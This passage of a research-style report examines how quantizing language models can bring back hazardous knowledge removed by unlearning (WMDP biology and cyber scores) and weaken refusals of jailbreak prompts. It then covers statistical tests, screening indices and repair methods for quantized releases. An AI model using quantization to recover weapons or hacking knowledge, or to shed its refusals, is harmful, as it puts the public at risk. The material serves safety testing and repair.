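They tested it on invented contracts and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the forgotten fact. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score from 0.007 to 0.167 for Llama 2 7B, left it at 0.060 for Gemma 7B, and lowered it from 0.012 to zero for Qwen2 7B. The effect was small in one model and absent in the other two. But invented contracts are a much narrower subject than biology or hacking, and the models had learned them in a short fine-tune.

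Fang and colleagues tested the removal of hazardous knowledge with their method, KUDA. It changes one table of weights in each of four neighbouring layers, which pushes the model's internal activations for the unwanted subject away from their original values. The team measured the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system. A model that guessed at random would score about 25 percent.

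| Model | Biology, original | Biology, unlearned, 16 bits | Biology, unlearned, 4 bits | Cyber, original | Cyber, unlearned, 16 bits | Cyber, unlearned, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.8 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 43.8 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 29.2 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.2 | 28.4 | 26.7 | 45.1 | 26.2 | 25.0 |

All six scores fell slightly at 4 bits, and none rose by more than 0.7 points at 8 bits. Some of the drop may reflect general damage, since the 4-bit Llama model also lost 7.7 points on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Fang and colleagues report this test only for their own method, so the results don't establish that KUDA's concentrated changes protected it.

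### Mixed results on hazardous knowledge

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, compared seven methods on WMDP, including LUNAR and their own proposal, MANSU. They used NF4, a 4-bit format whose sixteen values lie closer together near zero. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which originally scored 76.3 percent on the biology questions and 60.3 percent on MMLU:

| Method | Biology, 16 bits | Biology, 4 bits | MMLU, 16 bits |
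|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Gradient ascent, three layers only | 54.7 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| SimNPO | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| SimNPO with protected directions | 23.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| LUNAR | 62.1 | 63.8 | 57.1 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO, and the version listed below it avoids changes that would affect knowledge the model should keep. With both methods, the knowledge stayed removed at 4 bits only because they had already ruined the model's general abilities, as their MMLU scores show. LUNAR removed much less knowledge from this model than from models taught invented contracts.

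Sadhu and colleagues conclude that no existing method both removes a meaningful amount of knowledge and keeps it removed at 4 bits, but their results for NPO don't fit this well. On the chemistry questions, NPO lowered the Llama model's score from 53.3 percent to 25.3 percent, about the level of guessing, and the 4-bit version scored 22.7 percent. NPO also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6.5 points, which a developer might accept to remove weapons knowledge.

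The clearest failures came from Qwen3-8B, which originally scored 53.7 percent on the hacking questions. SimNPO reduced this to 27.0, but the 4-bit version scored 40.3. With protected directions, the score fell to 33.3, then rose to 44.3 after rounding to 4 bits. In both cases, rounding restored about half of what the method had removed. The second case is more worrying for a release decision because that model still scored 71.5 percent on MMLU, down from 74.1, and would have looked fit to publish.

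Sadhu and colleagues estimate that, across the existing methods, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between NF4 values. Most models' scores moved by less than four points when quantized, whereas all would have returned to roughly their original levels if rounding erased every change that small. Rounding explains why a 4-bit copy can recover knowledge, but not how much it recovers.

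MANSU is designed to make the forgetting survive quantization. It finds the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers, changes only weights there that matter little to other knowledge, and enlarges any change smaller than NF4's narrowest gap. In every test, its hazard scores fell by another 1 to 4 points at 4 bits. But a weight in one of the wider gaps can still round back to its old value, so the method's guarantee may not hold for every weight. The forgetting was also incomplete. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B still answered 58.1 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with 80.3 percent for the original.

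No model in these hazard tests has more than 8 billion parameters. The questions also test whether a model can recognise a correct answer, which is easier than guiding someone through dangerous work.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by filtering hazardous documents out of the training data. Quantizing the model then can't restore the hazardous knowledge, because the model never learned it.

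Zhang and colleagues included a small-scale version of this comparison. They rounded models fine-tuned without the news articles or novels that the other models had to forget:

| Test on the excluded text | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the news articles | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| Reciting the news articles | 20.8 | 18.5 |
| Questions about the novels | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Reciting the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

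Three scores fell and one rose by 2.9 points. On the same news questions, scores for the unlearned models in the earlier table rose by 5 to 24 points. The scores are above zero because a model can partly guess the answers or may have learned them elsewhere. These results support the argument for filtering, but leaving some articles out of a fine-tune is far easier than keeping a whole field of dangerous knowledge out of a model's main training data.

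Fang and colleagues had no equivalent model for WMDP, because hazardous knowledge is spread widely through training data. For the same reason, a filter is likely to miss some of it, and a stricter filter would also remove useful material on biology and computer security. Developers must also decide to filter before the most expensive stage of training, whereas they can apply unlearning to a finished model.

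Users can still supply the missing information to a filtered model. Shen and colleagues found that a model retrained without certain facts could use them again once they appeared in the prompt. A 4-bit copy of a filtered model also needs the usual tests of refusal and other behaviour.

### When the unlearned weights are public

If rounding restores hazardous knowledge, withholding the official 4-bit file doesn't help once the unlearned model's full-precision weights are public, because anyone can round them. Losing this protection is more serious than losing refusals, which a deliberate misuser can remove anyway. Knowledge missing from the full-precision model is harder to replace, so a 4-bit copy that restores it could substantially help someone planning an attack.

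The developer therefore has to test quantized copies before it publishes the full-precision weights. If the knowledge reappears in a copy, the developer can improve the unlearning or keep the full-precision weights private. It could also release only a quantized version that has passed the test, although further training might still bring the knowledge back. None of this helps if the developer has already published the model from before the unlearning.

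## Testing and repairing a version before publication

A publisher often has several candidate versions of a model, made with different methods or settings. The publisher has to compare each one with the original to check whether it still refuses harmful requests, because neither the number of bits nor a quality score shows this.

It makes sense to look for broken files first, because doing so takes little effort. The GPTQ file that Kaya excluded predicted text so badly that any quality check would have exposed it. Its loss rose by 9.3, compared with 0.08 for the AWQ version. A less obvious fault affected the MXFP4 version of Qwen2.5-3B, which sometimes failed to stop at the end of its reply and went on to write the user's next message. This happened in 10.5 percent of 200 replies to harmless prompts, and in none from the other versions tested. At that rate, a publisher who read 30 ordinary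 replies would have a 96 percent chance of seeing it.

### Counting the prompts that change

In a paired test, the original and the quantized version answer the same prompts, and a judge labels every reply. Prompts on which both versions get the same label reveal nothing about the difference between them, so the test uses only the others. These are Kaya's results for the 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts:

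| | 4-bit version complied | 4-bit version didn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original didn't comply | 13 | 207 |

The original complied with 180 prompts and the 4-bit version with 139. Of the 67 prompts whose label changed, 54 went from compliance to noncompliance and 13 went the other way, which accounts for the difference of 41. If rounding had no overall effect, each of those 67 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur about once in two million tests. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

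The same counts give the size of the shift and its uncertainty. If only the quantized version complied on *b* prompts, and only the original on *c*, then for *n* prompts

    shift          = (b − c) / n
    standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the shift is (13 − 54) / 400, or −10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The 95 percent interval, which is the shift plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −14.1 to −6.4, very close to the interval Kaya calculated by resampling the prompts. If each version had answered a separate set of 400 prompts, the standard error would have been 3.4 points, and matching the paired test's precision would have taken three times as many prompts.

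If a quantized version complies with fewer harmful requests than the original, a publisher should run the same test on harmless requests to see whether it also refuses more of those. On 210 harmless requests written like jailbreaks, the 4-bit version refused 17 that the original had answered and answered 5 that the original had refused.

### Why an 8-bit copy belongs in the test

An 8-bit copy shows how much the results move when rounding is too mild to matter much. On the jailbreak prompts, Kaya's 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 1.3 points less often than the original, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.0. The 4-bit version went through the same prompts, software and judge, so a fault in the test is unlikely to explain its 10-point drop. If the 8-bit copy had also dropped by 10 points, the publisher would first have to check the set-up, including the template that formats the conversation.

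The original and the quantized version should also run in the same software. Kaya compared files made for llama.cpp with the original running in llama.cpp, not in MLX. The originals' scores differed between the two programs by 2.5 points on one model's test and 0.8 points on the other's. Neither gap was statistically significant, but a publisher who mixed programs could mistake a gap like that for an effect of rounding.

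False alarms become more likely as a publisher tests more candidates. With seven harmless candidates, independent tests and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30 percent. Kaya adjusted for this with the Holm correction, which raises each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. One 8-bit llama.cpp file complied 2.8 points less often than its original, with a p-value of 0.027. Because it was one of four comparisons, that value was multiplied by four to give 0.11, and Kaya didn't count the difference as a real shift.

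### Setting the margin and the number of prompts

A test that finds no significant change may have been too small to detect one, so a publisher also needs a margin, the largest change it will accept. Kaya's margin was 5 points, so a version counted as equivalent to the original only if the whole 90 percent interval for the change lay between −5 and +5.

Llama-3.2-3B met this standard in the test that supplied a compliant start, with a shift of 0.0 and an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. Kaya's own labels for the same comparison gave a similar shift of +0.7, but they covered far fewer replies, and the interval of −9.1 to +10.7 was too wide to support any conclusion. Qwen3-4B's compliance on jailbreaks rose 3.8 points. The rise wasn't significant after correction, but its 95 percent interval reached 7.5 points, so the test didn't show that the version was safe.

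The publisher has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could see a 6-point loss and decide that 7 is tolerable. A 5-point margin won't suit everyone, and a company that builds a service for vulnerable people might choose 2.

The number of prompts needed depends on how often labels change as well as on the shift. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift at the 5 percent level, a good approximation is

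    prompts needed ≈ 7.85 × share of prompts that change / shift²

Kaya doesn't give this calculation, but the study's rates of change make it possible:

| Test of a 4-bit version | Labels that changed | Prompts to detect a 5-point shift | Prompts to show equivalence within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, compliant start | 8.0% | 250 | 270 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | 16.8% | 530 | 570 |
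| Llama-3.2-3B, compliant start | 18.5% | 580 | 630 |

A publisher that doesn't know the rate of change in advance should therefore plan for about 600 prompts. The last column assumes that the version hasn't really changed. If it actually complies 2 points more often, only 3 points remain before the margin, and the number in the middle row rises to about 1,150 prompts. Smaller margins require many more prompts, because halving the shift quadruples the number.

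If a publisher tests many candidates and picks the best, part of that candidate's good result is probably luck, so the publisher should retest it on new prompts. Even the large drop in Llama-3.2-3B's compliance shrank from 14.5 points on Kaya's first 200 jailbreaks to 10.3 on the next 400.

### A screen based on how refusals begin

Kadadekar proposes a shortcut for deciding which versions need direct safety tests. Models often refuse in stock phrases, and in this study the versions that refused less often also tended to drop the usual openings of their refusals and to refuse at greater length. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four measures of these changes. The last column gives the changes in the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, compared with the original.

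| Feature | What it measures | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-prefix share | Share of refusals that begin with the most common opening | −0.335 |
| Unique-prefix rate | Number of different openings, divided by the number of refusals | +0.405 |
| Normalised prefix entropy | How evenly refusals are spread across the openings | +0.319 |
| Mean refusal length | Average number of tokens in a refusal | +67.89 |

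If a model refuses ten requests, eight with the same opening and the other two each with a different one, its dominant-prefix share is 0.8 and its unique-prefix rate is 3/10, or 0.3. If a quantized version uses the common opening four times and six other openings once each, the figures become 0.4 and 0.7.

The features have different units, so the index first puts the size of each change on a scale from 0 to 1, then adds them with weights:

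    φ    = (|change| − smallest) / (largest − smallest)
    RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

The smallest and largest changes are those among the 45 quantized versions in the study that had a baseline for comparison. Each feature's weight is proportional to the strength of its correlation with the loss of refusals, which was 0.78 for the unique-prefix rate, 0.66 for length and 0.56 for the dominant-prefix share. Scores below 0.10 mean low risk, scores of 0.40 or more mean high risk, and scores in between mean moderate risk. The GPTQ version in the table scored 0.43.

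All ten versions that lost refusals while keeping their quality (nine "hidden dangers" and one near miss) scored above the low-risk cutoff, and 23 of the 45 versions fell below it. These results may overstate how well the index works on new versions, because Kadadekar calibrated it on the same 45. Kadadekar checked for this by removing one version at a time, recalculating the weights and scales from the other 44, and scoring the one removed. The results were the same, but the features and cutoffs still came from the full set, and other versions of the same model stayed in the data. Even if all ten had been new cases, a perfect score on so few would be compatible with a true detection rate of only 72 percent.

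The much simpler rule of testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K version would have covered all ten dangerous versions and left 22 of the 45 untested, only one fewer than the index. That rule also comes from looking at the results, so it may not hold elsewhere, but applying it requires only the version's label.

The index can also understate risk. Kadadekar tried it on published replies from two models, one of which refused 79 of 100 requests and the other none. The formula returned 0.0, the lowest possible risk, because a model that never refuses has no openings to measure. Kadadekar treats this result as insufficient data, and any software that calculates the index must do the same. The formula also ignores the direction of each change, so a version that refuses just as often but in different words could score as high risk.

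The index also saves little work on small models, because a publisher must still run harmful prompts through both versions and collect the refusals to calculate it. Kadadekar's full set of safety and general-knowledge prompts took about 35 GPU-hours for all 51 combinations of model and format, and the main judge's labels took another 15, so complete testing took about one GPU-hour per combination. The index is more useful as an extra warning sign than as a reason to skip the full tests. Kadadekar advises recalibrating it for models of 13 billion parameters or more, for other judges, and for prompts in other languages or with several turns.

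### Making the file again

If a version fails, the easiest repair is often to quantize the original again with a different method or settings. This can work because different methods make different rounding errors. For example, quantizing with AWQ removed the shift in Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B.

Storing weights at more bits doesn't guarantee a successful repair. A recipe that stored some of Qwen2.5-3B's weights at 6 bits instead of 4 raised its harmful continuations by 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for plain 4-bit rounding. If a publisher keeps making files until one passes, that file may also have passed by luck, which is another reason to confirm the result on new prompts.

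### Training the quantized version to copy the original

*Q-resafe* describes a repair that needs the original model and a set of prompts, but no human labels. Both versions answer each prompt. The method marks the original's reply as the better one and the quantized version's as the worse, then trains the quantized version with direct preference optimisation, a standard way to teach a model from such pairs:

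    loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being repaired assigns to a reply, p₀ is that probability before the repair, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training reacts. The loss falls when the original's reply becomes more likely and the quantized version's reply becomes less likely.

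To limit side effects, the method changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, ignoring the sign. It then trains a correction made of two thin matrices, as QLoRA does, applies it to the highest-scoring weights, and rounds it to the precision of the quantized file. It rescores the weights every 1,000 steps.

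For a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, the results depend heavily on the share of weights that the repair changes. MT-Bench scores the quality of a model's conversation out of 10.

| Share of weights updated | Harmful requests fulfilled | GPU-hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% (default) | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
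| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The full-precision model fulfilled 0.3 percent of the requests and scored 6.65 on MT-Bench. So the default repair restored nearly all the lost refusals, but it changed more than half of the weights, although the paper describes the safety-critical portion as small. The repaired version's higher MT-Bench score probably reflects the extra training on conversations. On AlpacaEval, another test of helpfulness, the repaired version scored 69.7 and the original scored 71.4.

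For Gemma 7B, the repaired 4-bit version fulfilled 10.1 percent of harmful requests, close to the original model's 9.2 percent. An unrepaired version made with QLoRA fulfilled 39.1 percent. The repair worked less well in harder conditions. After repair, the Llama model still fulfilled 12.4 percent of harmful requests at 2 bits. At 4 bits, it fulfilled 13.5 percent when the training text consisted of ten harmful examples.

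No model in these experiments has more than about 7 billion parameters, and the utility tests don't measure whether a repaired version refuses more harmless requests. The training also treats the original's reply as the better one every time, even when the quantized version's reply is safer. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's study complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, so this training would probably teach it to comply with them again. The method can bring a version back towards the original's behaviour, but it doesn't fix safety weaknesses that the original already had.

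An independent uploader could afford 1.2 GPU-hours, but anyone reproducing the work has to determine the correct width of the thin tables, which the paper gives as 2,048 in its main text and 128 in its appendix.

### Restoring refusals while quantizing

Many uploaders quantize models fine-tuned for a particular task. Fine-tuning can itself weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, especially if the training data includes a few harmful examples. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore those refusals.

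They start with the aligned model from before fine-tuning. At each layer, they train a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. The classifier calculates a score, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, and labels the request harmful if the score is positive and harmless if it is negative. It was right more than 90 percent of the time at every layer of the three models tested.

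The software then quantizes the fine-tuned model. It doesn't retrain the weights directly. Instead it adjusts the scales and clipping limits that determine how the weights and activations round, with a different goal for each kind of request:

    harmless request: loss = (output before rounding − output after rounding)²
    harmful request:  loss = λ × log(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

For harmless requests, the model should behave as it did before. For harmful ones, the loss pushes the activations towards the side that the aligned model associated with harm, where it usually refused. Without the constant λ, a classifier score of −3 gives a loss of 3.05 and a score of +3 gives a loss of 0.05, so the software concentrates on harmful requests that the fine-tuned model no longer separates from ordinary ones.

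Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on data in which 10 percent of the examples were harmful. In the table, the harmful score is the share of harmful requests that received a harmful reply, and MMLU is the general knowledge test.

| Version | Harmful score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| Repaired, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | 47.8% |
| Repaired, 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations | 13.6% | 45.4% |
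| Repaired, 4-bit weights and activations | 2.9% | 28.4% |

The version in the last row has the lowest harmful score but is the worst overall. Its knowledge score is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that its replies were too incoherent for the harmful score to be meaningful. The same thing happened when they calibrated only on harmful requests. A publisher that measures a repair has to check that the model can still write a useful reply.

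At 8 bits, the harmful score fell from 67.1 to 4.0 percent for Gemma 2 9B and from 60.4 to 5.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, while general-knowledge scores fell by about 2 points. The repair took 1.4 GPU-hours and 7 GB of memory for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, or about 40 minutes on a desktop RTX 4090. It used only 200 calibration requests, 150 of them harmful.

In these experiments, the method repairs damage from fine-tuning. They don't show whether it would restore refusals that a model loses only when it is quantized to 4 bits, which is the more common problem for a publisher of quantized versions. The 4-bit results are also weaker than the 8-bit ones, and no model tested has more than 9 billion parameters.

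### Leaving critical weights unrounded

Al Hakim and colleagues avoid training altogether. Their method finds the weights that matter most for fairness and safety, stores them at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. The score for each weight is

    score = (fairness − β × general) + (safety − β × general)

Each term is the average squared slope of a loss, so it is large when a small change in the weight changes that loss a lot. The safety term is computed on harmful requests from AdvBench. The fairness term is computed on pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and measures how much the weight affects the model's preference between them. The general terms are computed on Wikipedia text and ordinary instructions. Subtracting them lowers the score of weights that matter for the model's general behavior, and β controls how much the score drops.

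The main cost is space. If a share *k* of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest take 4.5, the file averages 16k + 4.5(1 − k) bits per weight:

| Share kept at 16 bits | Bits per weight | Memory for 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 15.2 GB |
| 5% | 5.1 | 17.1 GB |
| 10% | 5.7 | 19.1 GB |

The file also has to record which weights it protects. Software that can vary precision only between whole tables of weights would need changes to run it.

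Al Hakim and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and reported that it reduces the damage to fairness and safety with minimal trade-offs. However, they found only small and mixed changes in fairness from most quantization methods, so there was often little damage to repair. The results don't extend to larger models.

*Q-resafe* includes a similar experiment for AWQ, without the training step. The researchers varied the sampling settings to provoke harmful replies from Llama 2 7B. At one setting, the original fulfilled 29.8 percent of harmful requests, the AWQ version 37.1 percent, and a version with protected weights 30.6 percent. Conversation quality hardly differed between the two quantized versions. But the paper doesn't report what share of the weights stayed at 16 bits. If it was the usual 60 percent, the protected version averaged more than 11 bits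 per weight, and comparing it with a 4-bit file is weak evidence for the method.

### Choosing among three versions of Llama 3.2 1B

Kadadekar's table of dangerous versions includes three made from Llama 3.2 1B. All three scored higher than the original on quality, but refusal fell by 61.8 points with AWQ, 68.2 with GPTQ and 13.6 with Q3_K_S.

The following rule is illustrative. It isn't a standard that any of these researchers proposes. Before testing, the publisher sets a margin of 5 points for the rise in harmful compliance, and also checks that the version doesn't refuse many more harmless requests. It then acts on the 90 percent interval for the rise:

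- Publish if the whole interval is below 5 points.
- If the interval includes 5 points, test more prompts, or publish with a warning that gives the result.
- If the whole interval is above 5 points, repair the version and test it again.
- Withhold the version if the repair fails, or if a safer version would serve the same users.

The publisher should repair or withhold the AWQ and GPTQ versions, which fail by so much that their exact intervals don't matter. A warning wouldn't be enough, because few users would expect a version with better quality scores to have lost most of its refusals.

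Q3_K_S is a closer call, because the AI judge's labels show a smaller change than the direct measure of refusal. Kadadekar's table doesn't show how many prompts changed in each direction, so the publisher would have to run its own paired test. With 600 prompts, of which 90 change, the outcome might be any of these (the counts are invented):

| Only the quantized version complied | Only the original complied | Rise in compliance | 90% interval | Decision |
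|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 42 | 1.0 points | −1.6 to 3.6 | Publish |
| 57 | 33 | 4.0 points | 1.4 to 6.6 | Test more, or warn |
| 75 | 15 | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.5 | Repair or withhold |

A useful warning for the middle case would include the 4-point rise, its interval, the set of prompts and the judge, so that deployers could decide whether the version suits their purpose. A warning that the version "may behave differently from the original" would be too vague to help them decide.

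Whether to repair or withhold a version depends on what users would run instead. The 1-billion-parameter model takes about 0.6 GB at 4.5 bits per weight and 1.1 GB at 8.5. Most devices that can hold the smaller file can also hold the larger one, and Q8_0 barely changed refusal in Kadadekar's study. The publisher could therefore withhold all three versions, test a Q8_0 file and offer that instead. Repairing the AWQ version would make sense mainly for people whose software requires that format. The publisher would have to treat the repair as an experiment, because the published safety-patching results come from models about seven times as large.

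With a 27-billion-parameter model, many users couldn't switch to the 8-bit file, so the publisher would have a much stronger reason to make the repair.

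## How platforms and uploaders select quantized versions

The tests in the previous section take only a few hours for a small model, but public platforms rarely show that anyone has run them. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) examined quantized files from Ollama's library and Hugging Face and found no record on the pages or in the files that anyone had checked whether they work. Which version people run depends mostly on which precisions the uploader chose to make and which one their software offers first.

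### Who makes quantized versions, and how many exist

Hugging Face had 176,000 public GGUF models in May 2026, according to a count posted by its chief executive, Clément Delangue. About 5,100 new models appeared each month from October to February, and about 9,200 a month in March and April. Delangue thought a wave of new open-weight models had probably caused the rise.

That figure is an approximate count of quantized versions, because it leaves out formats such as AWQ and MLX and includes some GGUF files that hold ordinary 16-bit weights. Hugging Face has no single official marker for a quantized model, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf", "gptq" and "4bit", and excluded names that contained "unquantized". *The ATOM Report* (2026) leaves GGUF and MLX copies out of its count of derived models so that they don't inflate its figures for fine-tuning.

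A dataset on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, sorts the models derived from each developer's work by type:

| Original developer | Derived models | Quantized | Share quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 9,564 | 7.1% |
| Google | 74,703 | 3,187 | 4.3% |
| Meta | 38,818 | 3,597 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 672 | 4.0% |

Most of the models derived from Qwen's are adapters, small add-on corrections like those QLoRA trains. The quantized column totals about 17,000, far below the number of GGUF models. Part of the gap may come from GGUF copies of other people's fine-tuned models, and part from uploaders who don't state which model they started from.

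*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) gives a very different impression with older data, reporting that 69.3 percent of releases were quantized. That percentage covers only the 15,287 releases, out of 52,227, that stated how the model had been modified, and the data end in March 2024. The paper also counted conversion to 16 bits as quantization. Many releases gave no other sign of their type, so a good part of the 69.3 percent may be models at what is now normal full precision.

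Independent developers make many of the copies that people use. Hugging Face (2026) reports that their share of all downloads rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. It describes individuals and small groups who specialise in quantizing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. Companies do this too. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that names Unsloth as the third-largest source of derived models, after Qwen with 151,448 and Google with 82,506. Fortune (2026), which dates that report to 14 August, also quotes Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. Hugging Face and Alibaba probably define derived models differently. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

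Downloads are far more concentrated than uploads. The 200 most popular models of all kinds account for 49.6 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, while about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each. The most popular GGUF files also come from relatively few publishers. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) sampled the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories (the folders in which publishers keep a model's files) in August 2026. The 198 that contained model weights came from 61 publishers. Good testing by those publishers would protect many more users than the same effort spread across 176,000 models.

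Download counts are a rough measure of use. As *The ATOM Report* explains, a company that copies a model to its own servers may count as one download no matter how many people it serves, while automated software tests can download a small model repeatedly. Models also reach users through other sites. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7 percent of downloads to models at least two steps removed from the original, such as a quantized version of another person's fine-tune.

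Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. An uploader who publishes first therefore has an advantage over one who spends a month testing, and a correction that takes two months may reach few of the people who downloaded the faulty file.

### Broken files in Ollama's library

Patodiya tested 305 files from the official Ollama library in August 2026 to find out how often published files fail completely. The files came from 35 models that can write code, and each was no larger than 8 GB and had its precision in its name. They were all the eligible files in the 15 chosen model families. Patodiya also tested 22 popular files from uploaders on Hugging Face.

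Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short programming tasks, chosen from those that 23 working versions of Qwen2.5-Coder had all solved. A file was flagged if it solved at most two tasks while versions of the same model at 6 bits or more typically solved at least eight. This comparison separates quantization damage from a model's general weakness at coding. Patodiya then tested the flagged files on all 164 tasks and called a file non-functional if it solved fewer than 10 percent.

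Seven of the 305 files, or 2.3 percent, were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six. All seven were among the 48 tested files that were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with no more than 4 billion parameters, so about one in seven of that group failed. Four of the failed files came from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two from Llama 3.2 1B and one from Phi-3.5-mini. These three models make up 8.6 percent of the 35, with a 95 percent interval from 3.0 to 22.4 percent.

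A user might not notice the fault at once, because the broken files load normally and produce text at the usual speed. The version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B labelled q3_K_M was prompted for a one-line function that measures the length of a string. It produced a fluent introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but left out the code.

Ollama had followed its quantization recipe correctly, but the recipe didn't work for these models. Patodiya first concluded that Ollama had made the files incorrectly, after comparing them with files from bartowski, a prolific independent uploader. Bartowski guides the rounding with an importance matrix (llama.cpp's form of calibration data), which Ollama's files lacked. Patodiya then quantized the original weights without a matrix, and all five rebuilt files matched Ollama's in every table of weights.

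Adding an importance matrix repaired most of the damage to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The last column gives the range across three files made with different matrices, two by Patodiya and one by bartowski. Perplexity was 11.5 at full precision.

| Version | Perplexity of Ollama's file | Tasks solved by Ollama's file | Tasks solved with an importance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| q2_K | 66,391 | 0 of 164 | 104–113 |
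| q3_K_S | 920 | 0 of 164 | 13–30 |
| q3_K_M | 333 | 0 of 164 | 76–89 |
| q3_K_L | 373 | 0 of 164 | 77–86 |

Ollama's 4-bit version of the model solved 132 tasks. The repaired 2-bit file did better than any of the repaired 3-bit ones, and Patodiya doesn't yet know why. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked when Ollama quantized it with the same recipe and no matrix. A publisher therefore can't approve a recipe once for a whole family of models.

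### Which checks catch a broken file

The 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds per file on a desktop graphics card. All seven files it marked as suspects also failed the full test. Patodiya gave further tasks to 66 files that had not failed the screen and found none that were non-functional. That sample is too small to rule out misses, and as many as 22 of 223 such files could still be non-functional.

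Perplexity also separated the broken files from the working ones. All five rebuilt failures had at least 27 times the full-precision model's perplexity, while 4-bit versions of the same two models stayed within about 5 percent of it. A publisher could reject any file with more than, say, 20 times the original's perplexity, although Patodiya suggested a range for this limit only after seeing the results and didn't measure how many good files it would reject. Checking for repeated phrases and replies that ran to the length limit was simpler but worked less well, catching four of the seven failures and flagging six other files.

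These checks find files that barely work, but they can miss less severe damage. The 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed the screen with 13 of 15 tasks but solved only 10 of 49 others, compared with 28 for a 4-bit version. The tasks also involve only Python programming, so a file could pass all of them and still have lost most of its refusals, as several versions in Kadadekar's study had.

Some faults come from the settings packaged with the weights. Two files of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, from the uploader TheBloke, contained no template for formatting a conversation, so the software used a generic one. They solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks that way, and 98 and 101 with the right template. In 2024, llama.cpp's maintainers found that many older files lacked a setting specifying how to split text into tokens. Two years later, 26 of Ollama's 305 files still lacked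 it. Fourteen of those worked anyway, but the other 12, all from a smaller DeepSeek model, scored badly even at 16 bits. Patodiya's count of seven doesn't include these 12 because there was no healthy version to compare them with.

Patodiya proposes that a platform screen every low-bit file before publication. If a file fails, the platform would rebuild it with calibration and test it again. If the rebuilt file also fails, the platform would not release a version at that precision. This is similar to the previous section's rule for repairing or withholding versions, but it tests basic function instead of refusal, and a platform would need both tests.

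### Tracing a file to its source

A quantized file that works may still not match its name. Developers increasingly sign their releases, which lets users confirm that a file came from the developer and hasn't been changed. But the signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover the quantized copies that uploaders make from them. An uploader can sign a copy too, but this only proves who published it and doesn't prove that it was made from the stated weights.

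To check that, an outsider has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file. Other software shows that this is possible: Liu and Tsai note that more than 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical when independent machines rebuilt them. For quantized models, a rebuilder needs:

- the full-precision weights that the uploader started from
- the recipe, including the precision of each table of weights
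- the importance matrix, if the uploader used one
- the release of the quantization software, how it was compiled and the type of processor
- the tokenizer, chat template and other settings in the file.

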